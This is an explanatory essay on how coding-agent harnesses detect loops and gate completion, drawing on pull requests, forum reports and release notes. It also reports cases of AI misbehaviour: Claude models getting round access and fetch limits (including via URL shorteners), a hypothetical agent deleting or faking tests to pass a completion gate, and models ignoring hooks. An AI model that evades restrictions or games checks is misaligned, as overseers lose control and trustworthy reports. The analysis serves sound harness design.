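Comparing hashes can't detect an agent that tries small variations on a hopeless approach, so Gemini CLI also uses a language model to judge whether an agent is stuck. In early 2026 this judge was interrupting legitimate work by flagging batch operations, such as adding a header to many files, as unproductive loops, according to *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026), pull request 20701 in the google-gemini/gemini-cli repository.

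The main cause was that the harness gave the judge only the recent turns and left out the user's original request. If a user asks for a licence notice at the top of sixty files, the agent makes sixty edits with the same tool and nearly the same text. Anyone who has read the request can tell that the task requires this repetition, but from the last twenty turns alone the agent looks stuck.

SandyTao520 identified three more causes:

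- The judge's instructions were vague. Phrases like "a decent number of times" encouraged it to find loops, and an exception for gradual progress covered repeated edits to one file but not edits across files.
- Nothing in the instructions required the judge to compare arguments, so calls to one tool on different files looked like repetition.
- The checks came too early and too often for complex tasks. The first was at turn 30, with a default interval of three turns.

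The fix, added to Gemini CLI on 2 March 2026, puts the user's request in front of the recent turns. The new instructions tell the judge to compare file paths, line numbers and content, and they list batch edits, repeated builds and debugging as legitimate. The fix also moved the first check to turn 40 and changed the default interval between checks to ten turns. The minimum interval, which applies when the harness adjusts the frequency, rose from five turns to seven.

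An automated reviewer warned that passing the raw user request to the judge could let instructions in the request influence the judge. The developer then enclosed the request in tags to set it apart. The new tests confirm that the request reaches the judge, but they don't measure how often the judge is right. The pull request gives no rate of false stops before or after the change, so it is unknown how much the change reduced them.

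Users can also switch the detector off with the `model.disableLoopDetection` setting, which removes the protection along with the false stops. For Qwen Code, a coding agent with a similar switch, he-yufeng (2026) proposed in pull request 5036 of the QwenLM/qwen-code repository that the switch turn off only the checks that rely on guesswork. The harness would still stop an agent that keeps making an identical call. This would suit users whose batch edits set off false alarms, since each edit has different arguments. It would not help users who switched detection off because the agent was waiting for a build, since the legitimate calls in that case are identical.

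Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has wrongly stopped its agent over repeated text as well as repeated calls. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user reported asking for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer contains 98 zeros in a row, and Cursor cut it off as a repeating pattern. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, another user reported that Cursor stopped an agent that wrote similar sentences before each group of tool calls, even though the calls differed and the work was advancing. These are individual reports, but Cursor's staff wrote in a reply to *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* that loop detection can "trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes".

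### A loop spread across many messages

A detector also needs a rule for when to reset its count to zero. The developers of altimate-code, a coding agent built on OpenCode, found that their detector reset too often. It raised an alarm when the agent called the same tool 30 times, even with different arguments. But the harness created a new counter for every message the model wrote, so calls from earlier messages were not counted.

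anandgupta42 (2026), in pull request 835 of the AltimateAI/altimate-code repository, reported what this had let through. Usage data from 2,503 machines over 14 days contained 29,562 updates to the agent's to-do list. One machine accounted for 9,139 of them, in 28 sessions, or about 325 per session. Normal use is 5 to 15. The agent was making perhaps eleven updates in each message, far below the limit of 30, and over thirty messages these add up to 330. Three machines produced 63% of all the updates, so the fault was rare, but nothing in the detector limited it where it occurred.

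The fix counts updates over the whole session, warns at 25 and refuses updates from the 50th onwards. It has to ignore the arguments because the agent sends a slightly different list each time, so an exact signature would never match. A reviewer pointed out that a long, legitimate job could pass 50 updates and then stay blocked, so the developer added a function that lets an operator reset the count by hand.

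Other projects check a different span of the conversation. OpenHands examines everything since the user's last message. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a feature for developers who build agents on that company's model service, keeps its count of identical calls when a conversation is saved and resumed, and calls to other tools in between don't reset it. The count rises only if the model has received a result and then made the same call again, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. That seems a better definition of being stuck, since a model that sends five calls together hasn't yet seen any of their results.

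### Why a looser signature trades one error for the other

One signature is looser than another if it matches every pair of calls that the stricter one matches. Dropping the result makes a signature looser, and dropping the arguments as well makes it looser still. With the same window and threshold, a looser signature never gives a lower count, so it catches every loop that the stricter one catches. It also produces all of the stricter one's false stops and usually adds new ones.

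AtomCode, another coding agent, dropped an earlier detector based on approximate matching because it wrongly flagged batches of similar commands on remote machines, according to a comment in the source of *atomcode-core 4.23.1*. Its replacement requires the tool's name and arguments to match exactly. This is enough to catch the case described in the comment, in which a model ran the same compiler check 22 times, but it misses loops with small variations.

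Those variations are common, and most of them are harmless. Chen and colleagues looked for near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned an identical result or differed only by a small edit. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B made at least one near-duplicate call in 76% of tasks and at least one exact repeat in 29%. The odds of failure were 0.68 times as high in tasks with near-duplicates as in tasks without them, but 1.62 times as high in tasks with exact repeats as in tasks without those. A detector that flagged every near-duplicate would therefore flag about three quarters of all tasks, and it would flag tasks the agent went on to solve more often than tasks it failed.

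In the same data, tasks in which the agent switched from one set of arguments to another and straight back had 3.1 times the odds of failure, so this broader pattern may deserve an alarm. Only about 3% of tasks, or roughly thirty runs, contained it, so the estimate is imprecise. None of these ratios shows that repetition caused the failures, because agents probably repeat themselves more on hard tasks.

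### How small error rates add up

Even a detector that is almost always right can stop a large share of long runs, because it gets a new chance to be wrong at every check. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 0.5% of checks on a healthy agent, and that the checks are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If the harness ended a run at the first alarm, it would wrongly stop 39% of healthy runs. Keeping this share below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 checks.

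The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often agents really get stuck. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs are stuck, that each run is checked 100 times, and that the detector catches all 50 stuck runs. It would also stop about 374 of the 950 healthy runs, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. A developer who tested the detector only on recordings of stuck agents would find no errors.

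Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive windows overlap and a batch edit that looks like a loop at turn 40 will probably still look like one at turn 50. False alarms are therefore concentrated in fewer runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check, a run of 100 checks averages half a false alarm. If the alarms come in clusters of ten, only about 5% of runs have any, but those runs involve the same few kinds of task, so the detector repeatedly stops the users who do that work. The complaints about Gemini CLI and Cursor fit this pattern, since many of them involve batch edits and long tasks.

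Checking less often creates fewer chances for a false stop. With the intervals at their defaults, the language model in Gemini CLI checked a 100-turn task 24 times before the March change and seven times after it. At the same illustrative 0.5% chance per check, the risk of a false stop falls from 11% to about 3%. But detection is slower. An agent that starts trying pointless variations at turn 5 can now continue until a check at turn 40, rather than turn 30.

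Requiring two different checks to agree also lowers the false-alarm rate. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, first compares signatures made from each action's type, text and position on the screen. If the signatures suggest a loop, the harness shows a language model the task, the current screenshot and the recent actions. It intervenes only if the model confirms the loop or recommends a change of strategy. Suppose the signatures wrongly suggest a loop in 5% of checks and the model wrongly confirms a tenth of those, which gives a combined false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the signatures catch 90% of real loops and the model confirms 80% of those, however, the system catches only 72%. *CANDID* also uses the same model to run the agent and to confirm loops, so a misunderstanding that got the agent stuck may lead the model to misjudge the loop.

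### Progress depends on the task

Loop detectors use repetition as a proxy for a lack of progress. Measuring progress directly would avoid many of these errors. Roitman suggests raising an alarm when the agent's state hasn't changed for k steps, but someone has to decide which changes count. An agent that repeatedly adds a blank line to a file and removes it changes the state at every step and accomplishes nothing, while an agent waiting for a build may be right to wait even though nothing it can observe is changing.

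For some tasks, a good measure of progress is obvious. In the licence example, it is the number of files that still lack the notice. If this number keeps falling, the agent is working, and if it stays at forty for ten edits, something is wrong. This measure is useless for fixing a bug, where the number of failing tests would be more natural. But that count can also mislead, because a correct repair sometimes breaks several tests before the agent has updated the rest of the code.

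OpenRouter lets the developer of each tool write a function called `loopKey` that determines which calls count as the same. Without it, the detector compares all the inputs, and a model that adds a fresh timestamp to every call never triggers it. A `loopKey` that picks out only the search terms would ignore the timestamp. The function can also exempt a call from the count. That would protect the agent waiting for its build, but it would also let the agent poll a crashed server until some other limit ended the run.

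To tell a slow build from a crashed server, the developer needs to know how long builds normally take. A count of checks doesn't measure time, because twenty checks may take twenty seconds or an hour, depending on how long the agent pauses between them. If the project's builds usually finish within twelve minutes, an alarm after twenty minutes of "running" would catch most crashes and interrupt few healthy builds.

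## What happens after the alarm: warnings, blocked calls, questions and forced stops

Once a detector has flagged a run, the harness can add a warning to the model's context, refuse the call, ask a person whether to continue, or end the run. The choice matters even when the alarm is correct, because it determines who has to act next. The model has to respond to a warning or a refusal, a person has to answer a question, and whoever started the run has to decide what to do after a stop. If nobody is there to act, or if the action restores the old situation, the agent gets stuck again, this time because of the patch.

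### Warnings

Gemini CLI used to end the agent's turn at the first alarm. Pull request 20763 in the google-gemini/gemini-cli repository, *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback* by aishaneeshah, gave the agent one chance to recover. At the first alarm, the harness cuts off the model's current output and starts a new turn with a message. The message contains a description of the suspected loop and a request to confirm that the model is making progress or rethink its approach, and to avoid repeating calls "without new results". A second alarm ends the turn, even if a different check raised it. The alarm count resets when the user sends a new request. If the agent has only one turn left at the first alarm, the harness skips the warning and stops at the turn limit.

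The harness warns only once per request, so the warnings can't form an endless loop themselves. But a warning may only delay a false stop. An agent waiting for a slow build can correctly reply that it is making progress. The check that compares calls ignores this reply, though the language-model judge might consider it. If either check raises a second alarm, the turn ends. The tests for this change simulate the alarms, so they confirm the order of events but don't measure how often a warned model escapes its loop.

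A model can also keep repeating a tool call after receiving a clear message. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer described a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user asked for five of a product, the model called the cart tool, and the tool confirmed the change. Instead of replying to the user, the model repeated the call, even when the tool returned the error "Multiple calls with the same arguments are not allowed." The developer saw such loops in almost 70% of interactions. The developer who started the thread reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated successful calls for hours, in some cases for 37 hours, and that 83 requests to the model in one day cost more than £400.

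These are individual accounts of 2025 models, and newer models may follow such messages better. But the accounts fit the copying effect that Gumaan measured in small models, since each error comes with another copy of the call. A later commenter in the thread warned that an error fed back indefinitely can become part of the loop, and recommended halting after one duplicate call without progress, or two for tools that only read. That would end the cart loop quickly, but it would also stop the agent that is waiting for its build when it checks for the third time.

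Warnings also have to be accurate. In altimate-code, the first version of anandgupta42's cap on to-do list updates warned the model that the harness would discard the list after 50 updates, but the code actually kept the list and refused further changes. A model that acted on the warning might have used several calls to save the list elsewhere. After a reviewer noticed the mistake, the developer rewrote the message to say that the harness keeps the current list.

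### Blocked calls

When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a refusal instead of a result. The call has no effect, but the next request to the model still costs money. OpenRouter, whose detector has a separate threshold for each type of response, warns that a block without a stop lets a model retry the refused call forever unless another limit ends the run. This is the cycle between BLOCKED and WARNED in the build example. OpenRouter's software prints a warning if a developer's settings include a block without a stop.

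altimate-code's to-do list cap has the same gap, because no later threshold ends the session once the harness has begun to refuse updates. The refusal does give an obedient model something to do. It explains that the harness has already saved the list, and it asks the model to continue with its work and to put any remaining tasks in its next reply. For a model that keeps calling anyway, a reviewer worried about the usage data, which could fill with more than 9,000 loop events per session. anandgupta42 changed the harness to send that event only at the first refusal. The data are now cleaner, but the event no longer shows whether the model moved on or kept calling for hours.

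OpenRouter also lets a developer switch models instead of changing the message. At a chosen threshold, a stronger model runs the next turn, and then the cheaper one takes over again. A cap limits how often this can happen in one conversation, and once it is reached, the weaker responses apply. If the stronger model doesn't find a way forward in its single turn, the cheaper model resumes with nearly the same context in which it got stuck.

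A capable model may also find a way around a block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did this. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which loads web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

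Anthropic's cases involved access restrictions rather than loop blocks. Developers restrict access when the agent should not have the data or make the request, so every way around the restriction is a violation. They block a loop because a call appears useless, and they usually want the agent to find another way. Anthropic's cases are therefore little help in estimating how often agents evade loop detectors. They show that a capable model may look for another route after a refusal, which many loop messages encourage. For example, a message proposed for altimate-code includes an instruction to try "a fundamentally different strategy". Using the same instruction after refusing a request for paid data would encourage the behaviour that Anthropic reported.

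A harness therefore needs different messages for the two cases. After a loop block, the message can suggest another method. After an access refusal, it should state that the limit covers every method and that the agent should report the obstacle to the user. For the most serious cases, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the model doesn't choose the next step.

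### Questions that nobody can answer

A question pauses the run until a person replies, and the model receives nothing in the meantime. Older OpenCode documentation lists a permission called `doom_loop`, which determined what happened when the loop detector raised an alarm. By default, the harness asked the user whether to continue. This is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm when the user is at the terminal, because they may know that the build is slow.

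In issue 18108 of the anomalyco/opencode repository, a user describes what happened when nobody was at the terminal. The sequence begins with a request for a large file, such as a Markdown document of more than 35 kilobytes.

1. The model has to put the whole file into a single `write` call. OpenCode limited each reply to 32,000 tokens, although Claude Opus could produce 128,000. The model's reasoning counted towards the same limit, so 14,000 tokens of reasoning left only 18,000 for the call, and the output broke off in the middle of the file.
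2. Tool calls use JSON, a text format in which every opening quotation mark and bracket needs a closing one. The fragment lacked them, so OpenCode could not read it. The harness returned a general error about an invalid tool call, with no mention of the length limit.
3. The model started the file again from the beginning. The output broke off at a different point, so the arguments were different too, and the detector found no repetition.

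These steps could repeat indefinitely. The result is a livelock that the detector misses, because each failed attempt leaves a different fragment.

The detector could still go off later. According to the report, a model that tries to recover by writing the file in smaller pieces may send an identical call three times. The alarm then interrupts the agent just when it has found an approach that might work.

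If this happened in a sub-agent (a second agent that the main one starts for part of the task), no one could answer the harness's question, because the sub-agent had no terminal interface of its own. The harness waited for a reply with no time limit, and the parent agent waited for the sub-agent, also with no limit. Cancelling the parent did not end either wait, because the cancellation reached the model's output but not the permission check.

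The livelock had become a deadlock. The sub-agent was waiting for the user, the parent was waiting for the sub-agent, and the user was waiting for the parent without knowing there was a question. The reporter saw the parent stay blocked for 20 to 30 minutes, until a separate program that looks for stale tasks cancelled the session. OpenCode had no time limit of its own, so without that program the wait could have lasted indefinitely.

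The reporter's first proposed repair deals with the start of the chain, where the tool's name is valid but its arguments are incomplete. The harness should then send the model a message that its output hit the limit and that it should split the work. Zeyliger made a similar repair in *loop*, a change to another coding harness, using an error message to ask the model for smaller changes. The reporter also suggested raising the limit to 64,000 tokens, which would make the failure rarer but wouldn't help the agent recover from it. These repairs still leave no one to receive the sub-agent's question. To fix that, the reporter proposed extending cancellation to the permission check, as well as either automatically refusing such questions in sub-agents or adding a timeout.

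OpenCode has since changed several parts of this design. According to OpenCode's *Changelog*, sub-agents began running in the background and reporting back in version 2.3.0, so the parent no longer has to wait. OpenCode's *Permissions*, the manual for version 2, states that `doom_loop` is no longer a core permission, and the general-purpose sub-agent may not ask the user questions. Permission requests can still arise because the default rules require approval before an agent reads `.env` files, which often contain passwords. When no user is present, the program that runs OpenCode has to handle these requests.

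Moving a sub-agent to the background frees the parent, but the user may still miss a permission request. In *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears*, a Cursor user reported that the approval button could vanish after they switched between the main conversation and the sub-agent's. The sub-agent then waited indefinitely while the user was at the computer, and the list of agents gave no sign that it needed attention.

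### Questions with an automatic answer

When no one is available to answer, a developer can have the harness answer instead. In `opencode run`, the command for running OpenCode from a script, the harness refused every permission request automatically. radical-beard (2026) reported in pull request 14607 of the anomalyco/opencode repository that the agent received errors, retried a few times and gave up, so users saw it list a directory and exit. The model's own questions to the user could instead hang the process, because a setting meant to remove the question tool in such runs never reached the code that assembles the list of tools.

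radical-beard proposed approving permission requests automatically, while keeping explicit prohibitions in force. If the model tried to ask a question, the harness would tell it to use its best judgment and proceed. The proposal was still open in March 2026. Some platforms had gone further. A reply in *Getting Sub-agents to work in workspaces* explains that an OpenCode session can hang with nobody there to approve its requests. OneDev, the development platform under discussion, therefore starts OpenCode with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

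Automatic approval defeats a loop alarm's only purpose, whereas for an ordinary permission, such as writing to a directory, it gives up a safeguard but lets the work continue. anandgupta42 documented this problem in pull request 658 of the AltimateAI/altimate-code repository, opened in April 2026. The harness asked for permission after 30 calls to the same tool, then reset the count to zero. In runs without a user, it approved its own request, so the agent could keep calling the tool indefinitely, with another automatic approval after every 30 calls.

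According to the developer's usage data, the agent in one four-hour session made 10,943 calls to the file-editing tool, or roughly one every 1.3 seconds. It also updated its to-do list 1,791 times and consumed about 98.8 million input tokens. If the detector kept counting through the whole session, it raised 364 alarms about the editing tool alone, and the harness dismissed every one.

The proposed repair kept a second count, of how often each tool had reached the limit, which approval did not reset.

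| Calls to one tool | Response |
|---|---|
| 30 | Ask for permission |
| 60 | Add a warning and ask for permission |
| 90 | End the session |

The warning could help only if the model received it, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it would. altimate-code can label text written by the harness as "synthetic". anandgupta42 first left the label off so that the model would read the warning. One reviewer objected that the harness would then resend the warning with every later request, so a model that had corrected itself would keep reading that it was stuck. An automated fix added the label. Two automated reviewers, Cubic and CodeRabbit, then objected that the harness removes synthetic text before it builds the prompt. The warning would have appeared only on screen, and in a run without a user, nobody would have seen it.

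The first reviewer had also claimed that the harness doesn't filter synthetic text out of the agent's own messages, where the patch put the warning. If so, the model would have read the warning on every later turn, with or without the synthetic label. The developer reported that the 46 existing tests passed, but the patch added no test of the warning. A test that inspected the model's next prompt would have settled the dispute.

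The stop at 90 calls has a weakness that the reviewers did not raise. The title of the pull request limits the problem to runs without a user, but the code ends every session at the third alarm and does not distinguish a person's considered approval from an automatic one. Suppose an agent has to change 120 files with one call each. Even if a user confirms at 30 calls and again at 60 that the work is legitimate, the harness ends the session at 90 without asking.

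The stop may also have missed some of the loops it was designed for. The patch kept its second count in the same place as the first, which anandgupta42 found in May was reset with every message. A loop that ran across many messages but added only a little to the count in each would never have reached 90. The pull request was still open in June 2026.

### Forced stops

A forced stop ends the run, so the model receives nothing more, and the user gets an explanation only if the developer has written one. OpenClaw reserves an immediate stop for a case with unusually strong evidence that the agent is stuck. The harness aborts the run if, after compaction, the agent repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result within a set window.

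A person or a script may restart a stopped agent. In Gemini CLI, a new request resets the alarm count, which is reasonable when a person has read the explanation and changed the instructions. But if a script sends "continue" after every stop, the reset has the same effect as automatic approval, and the loop resumes. In OpenRouter's design, a new message from the user lifts the stop but doesn't reset the count of repeated calls, so the detector catches a model that goes straight back to repeating, even if a script sent the message. However, if a user has checked the build server and tells the agent to keep waiting, the detector may stop the agent again the next time it checks the build, unless the developer has made an exception for that tool.

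A stop can also be mistaken for success. In another outcome in issue 18108, OpenCode treated a reply that had hit the length limit as a normal end and silently closed the session with the file unwritten. A parent agent or script that checks only whether the session ended could go on to the next task as if the file existed. Developers should give a forced stop its own status and have the harness report what the agent had and hadn't done.

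The code that stops a loop can also affect healthy runs. In altimate-code's pull request 658, the new stop used the same variable as ordinary permission refusals. CodeRabbit warned that any refusal would now stop processing immediately and could skip the records the harness normally writes at the end of a step. The suggested fix was a separate variable for loop stops.

According to OpenCode, since version 2.3.1 a shell command that exceeds its time limit moves to the background instead of being stopped, and the agent is notified when it finishes. An agent that starts a build this way doesn't need to check on it, so there are no repeated checks that a loop detector could mistake for a loop.

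### A recipient, a time limit and a next state

These failures suggest that every response to an alarm needs a recipient who exists, a limit on how long the harness waits, and a defined next state if that limit passes.

| Response | Recipient | Limit on waiting | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode's question in a sub-agent | Nobody | None | None without an answer | Deadlock |
| altimate-code's warning at 60 calls | The model or nobody, depending on the reviewer | No wait | The agent continues | The loop may run on to 90 calls |
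| A block with no stop behind it | The model | No wait | The model chooses again | Livelock if it repeats the call |
| altimate-code's automatic approval | The harness itself | No wait | The count returns to zero | Livelock |
| Gemini CLI's warning and stop | The model, then the user | No wait | The turn ends at the second alarm | An end, though perhaps a false stop |

The rule explains the deadlock but not the automatic approval, which met its three conditions (a recipient, an immediate answer and a defined next state) and still allowed 10,943 calls. The rule needs a fourth condition, that each pass through the response uses up part of an allowance that neither the model nor an automatic answer can refill. Gemini CLI meets this condition within a single request because it gives the agent only one recovery.

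Even with all four conditions, the harness guarantees only that the run ends. Suppose a sub-agent is waiting for the six-check build, and the harness raises an alarm at every third identical call. At the first alarm, it sends the question to the parent's user and waits up to ten minutes for an answer. If none comes, it refuses the call and restarts the count, and a second alarm ends the run with a report. This stops a stuck agent after six attempts and a little over ten minutes, but it also stops a healthy agent that is still waiting for the build, because the harness has carried out only four of its six checks.

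The healthy agent could finish under a different default, in which the harness allows ten more checks, once, if nobody answers the question. The agent would then read "finished" on its sixth check, and a stuck agent would stop after twelve. Checking a build server twelve times does little harm, but repeating a payment or email twelve times could do a lot. For calls like those, the harness should refuse when nobody answers, even though refusing will sometimes end a run that was going well.

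## Rules that decide when an agent may finish

Loop detectors end runs that go on too long, but agents also stop too early. In the plain agent cycle, any reply without a tool call ends the run, so an agent that writes "I have fixed the bug" finishes even if the bug remains. Stopping without a test was the most common failure in Trivedy's recorded runs. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes how a company using Claude Code replaced written instructions with scripts because the assistant kept skipping steps.

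A completion gate is a scripted check that must pass before the harness lets the agent finish. The model can no longer decide on its own to stop, which helps when it wrongly thinks it is done but is harmful if the check itself is wrong.

### How a gate sends the agent back to work

Completion gates in Claude Code are called Stop hooks. Suppose a developer has written a Stop hook that runs the project's tests, and a user asks Claude Code to fix a program that misreads dates.

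1. The model edits the date function and replies that the bug is fixed. The reply contains no tool call, so the harness runs the hook before ending the turn.
2. The script runs the tests, and one fails.
3. The script writes a reason, such as "test_leap_year fails: expected 29 February, got 1 March", and exits with code 2, which means "block".
4. The harness gives this reason to the model as its next instruction, and the model goes back to work.
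5. The model corrects the function and stops again. The tests pass, the script exits with code 0, and the turn ends.

Test programs usually exit with code 1 when a test fails, but according to Anthropic, most events treat codes other than 0 and 2 as errors in the hook and let the action proceed. A Stop hook that runs the bare test command may therefore never block anything. Setting `onFailure` to `block` makes such errors block the action, but then a script that crashes every time will block every attempt to finish.

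A gate can make the model take another turn but can't ensure that it uses the turn well. In *Tell HN*, an April 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, a Claude Code user described a hook that blocks the agent from finishing if it has changed source files without running the tests afterwards. The user reported that Claude 4.7 routinely ignored the hook's instructions. The user also said that the same setup had worked with earlier models, which makes a change in the model's behaviour a more likely cause than a configuration fault. Such faults can look similar because Claude Code ignores a hook's decision if other text comes before it in the output.

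### A condition the agent cannot meet

Now suppose the tests need a database server that is down, so they fail whatever the agent does to the date function. If the gate checks only whether the tests pass, the model can respond in three ways.

| What the model does | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the code and runs the tests again | Blocks | Livelock |
| Explains that the database is down and stops | Blocks | Livelock, and the explanation doesn't end the run |
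| Deletes the tests or makes them pass without checking anything | Lets the agent finish | False completion |

The agent can end the run only by responding dishonestly. The gate still leaves a path to an end from every state, so a developer who checked only that property, described earlier for supervisors, would approve it. To find the problem, the developer must first count cheating as a forbidden action. The search then shows that no permitted path is left.

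Bugs in a gate can also make it impossible to satisfy. Mensch describes gates that accepted a bypass file as permission to finish. Sometimes the gate had just refreshed another file, which made a newly written bypass file look too old, so the gate kept blocking the assistant as it retried. The company added three recovery rules to the notes that the assistant reads, including one to touch the bypass file again before retrying. The gates were themselves a fix, meant to avoid relying on the model to follow written instructions, but the recovery rules depended on it doing so.

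Other gates block at the wrong moment. Stop hooks run whenever Claude finishes a response, even if it only stopped to ask a question. An agent might end its turn by asking whether 03/04 means March or April. If a test is failing, the gate sends the agent back to work, and the model may guess the answer before the user can reply. A script could inspect the final message and let questions through, but an agent could then add a question such as "Shall I continue?" to avoid the tests.

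An agent waiting for a build has a similar problem. It may have started the build in the background and ended its turn until the result arrives. A gate that requires the result will wake the agent immediately, when all it can do is check the build server, and those checks might set off a loop detector. Claude Code's `/goal` command had a version of this fault, because its check could run while background commands or sub-agents were still working, until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.143. Four days later, on 19 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a list of running background tasks to the data that Stop hooks receive, so that a script can distinguish a finished agent from a waiting one.

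### The flag and the cap in Claude Code

Claude Code gives every Stop hook a flag called `stop_hook_active`. It is false when the agent first tries to stop and true when the agent is already continuing because a hook blocked it from stopping. Anthropic recommends that scripts check the flag and let the agent stop if it is true.

This prevents an endless loop, but the gate checks only once. In the database example, the agent receives one failure message and can then stop with an honest explanation. In an ordinary run, though, the agent can respond to the failed test with a bad repair, which the gate accepts without testing. Anthropic mentions an alternative in which the script reads the session record and works out whether the condition can still be met. That script is harder to write, and it needs a rule for telling a difficult repair from an impossible one.

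Since version 2.1.143, released on 15 May 2026, Claude Code has limited how many times in a row Stop hooks can continue a turn, in case a script ignores the flag. After eight consecutive continuations, the harness overrides the next block and ends the turn with a warning. Users can change this limit with `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP`. Anthropic listed the change as a fix for Stop hooks that block "repeatedly looping forever". Mensch places it in version 2.1.147, but it appears in the release notes for 2.1.143.

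Mensch welcomed the cap because a person previously had to notice a stuck gate, which doesn't work when an agent runs overnight or six agents run in parallel. Mensch advised against raising the cap. The legitimate exceptions at the company were gates that checked a slow remote system, and Mensch thought those should let the turn end and deliver the result later.

However, the cap is narrower than Mensch's description of it, in which the assistant can always end its turn. According to Anthropic, the count of consecutive continuations now goes back to zero each time Claude calls a tool. Suppose the database is down and the agent responds to each block by running the tests again:

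| Event | Count of consecutive continuations |
|---|---|
| The gate blocks the agent | 1 |
| The agent runs the tests, which fail | 0 |
| The gate blocks the agent | 1 |
| The agent runs the tests, which fail | 0 |

The count never reaches eight, however long this continues. The cap stops an agent that replies only with text, such as one that keeps explaining that the database is down, but an agent that obeys the gate and keeps trying can continue until some other limit ends the run.

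The reset is useful because an agent that repairs twelve failing tests one after another may run into the gate twelve times and make progress each time, and a cap on the total would stop it at the ninth. But any tool call triggers the reset, even one that does nothing, so the model can refill its own allowance. This violates the last condition from the discussion of alarms, that neither the model nor an automatic answer can refill the allowance.

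A script can keep its own total for each user request, in a file that the agent has no permission to change:

```
if the tests pass:
    let the agent stop, with status "passed"
else if this request has had fewer than 10 blocks:
    add 1 to the total, block, and return the test output
else:
    let the agent stop, with status "tests still failing"
```

This gate checks every repair and still ends, provided the agent keeps returning to it.

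### The "impossible" verdict

A count can't show whether a condition is hard or impossible to meet, so Claude Code also lets a language model decide whether the agent may finish. In a prompt-based hook, the harness sends a Claude model the developer's question and the event data, and the model answers whether the condition holds. If it doesn't hold, the model's reason becomes the agent's next instruction. According to Anthropic, the judging model can also mark the condition as `impossible`, and the harness then lets the turn end.

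Users can set up such a gate without writing any configuration by using the `/goal` command, which Anthropic added on 11 May 2026. The command takes a condition and keeps Claude working until the condition is met. It is a prompt-based Stop hook that lasts for one session.

In the database example, the verdict lets the agent finish honestly. The agent explains that the server is down, the judge agrees that no change to the code can help, and the turn ends. But the verdict is defined for conditions that can never be satisfied, and a server that is down now may be back in ten minutes. A judge that applies the definition strictly will send the agent back to work. The developer can avoid this by writing the condition as, for example, "the tests pass, or the agent has shown that the test server is unavailable".

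A prompt-based hook also has limited evidence to work from, because it makes a single call to the judging model and can't open files or run commands. Anthropic recommends it only when the hook's input is enough for the decision. That input includes the agent's last message, where the agent claims to be finished or blocked. If the agent has misread an error and confidently reports that the task is impossible, the input may contain little evidence to the contrary.

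Claude Code has another type of gate, the agent-based hook, which starts a sub-agent that can read files and search the code, for up to 50 turns of tool use and 60 seconds by default. The sub-agent could discover that the database server is running and that the agent used the wrong address. But agent-based hooks, which Anthropic classes as experimental, don't support the `impossible` verdict, and the judge that does support it can't investigate. A developer who wants both features has to write an ordinary script that tests the database connection and lets the agent stop if the server doesn't respond.

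### Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI's Codex went in the other direction from Claude Code. Pull request 13276 in the openai/codex repository, *start of hooks engine* (eternal-openai, 2026), added its first hooks on 10 March 2026. In that version, a Stop hook could not block the agent from finishing twice in a row. If it blocked again, the harness ignored the second block and warned the user that it had done so "to avoid an infinite loop".

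Three days later the same developer removed the limit. Eternal (2026) wrote in pull request 14532, *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, that the change would "enable stop hooks to loop forever if they'd like to". Under the old rule, a stop hook that ran the tests could reject a first repair but had to accept the second, even if it was worse. Under the new rule the hook can reject both, and the author of the script is responsible for ending the loop. In May, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that in version 0.133 the agent still continued when a hook blocked it from stopping and gave a reason.

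Codex gives script authors two ways to let a run end. One is the same `stop_hook_active` flag as in Claude Code, which the sample script in the pull request uses to let the agent finish on its second attempt. The other is an explicit order to end the run. In Eternal's code, this order overrides another hook's block, so a developer could add a second hook that counts attempts and ends the run at the tenth, without changing the blocking hook.

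The same change made the gate's feedback permanent. The harness used to add the message only to the next request, but it now stores the message in the conversation, and a test confirms that it is still there when a user resumes the session. This keeps the gate's requirements available to the model, but it also leaves "the tests fail" in the context after the tests have passed, next to every later failure message. When several hooks block at once, Codex joins their messages into one. Eternal later changed this feedback from a hidden developer message to a user message, to match the way OpenAI trains its models to continue after a turn. A model may then treat a faulty gate's message as something the user wants.

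In Gemini CLI, the corresponding hook runs after the agent has produced its final response. If a script denies the response, the harness gives the agent a reason and has it try again. The scripts also rely on a flag that shows whether they have already denied an attempt. Because of a bug, the harness lost the flag when it started a retry, so each attempt looked like the first. A script meant to deny only the first attempt therefore denied every attempt.

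Reading such a script line by line would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was in the harness. Only a test with at least two denials in a row can expose it. Eternal's tests for Codex include one in which a hook blocks twice, and it checks that the flag is false on the first attempt and true on the second and third.

### What agents do when they may not stop

A gate with a useful message gives the model something to work on, but a harness can also keep an agent going without giving it any information. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business over many months. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. When a model replied without calling a tool, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools."

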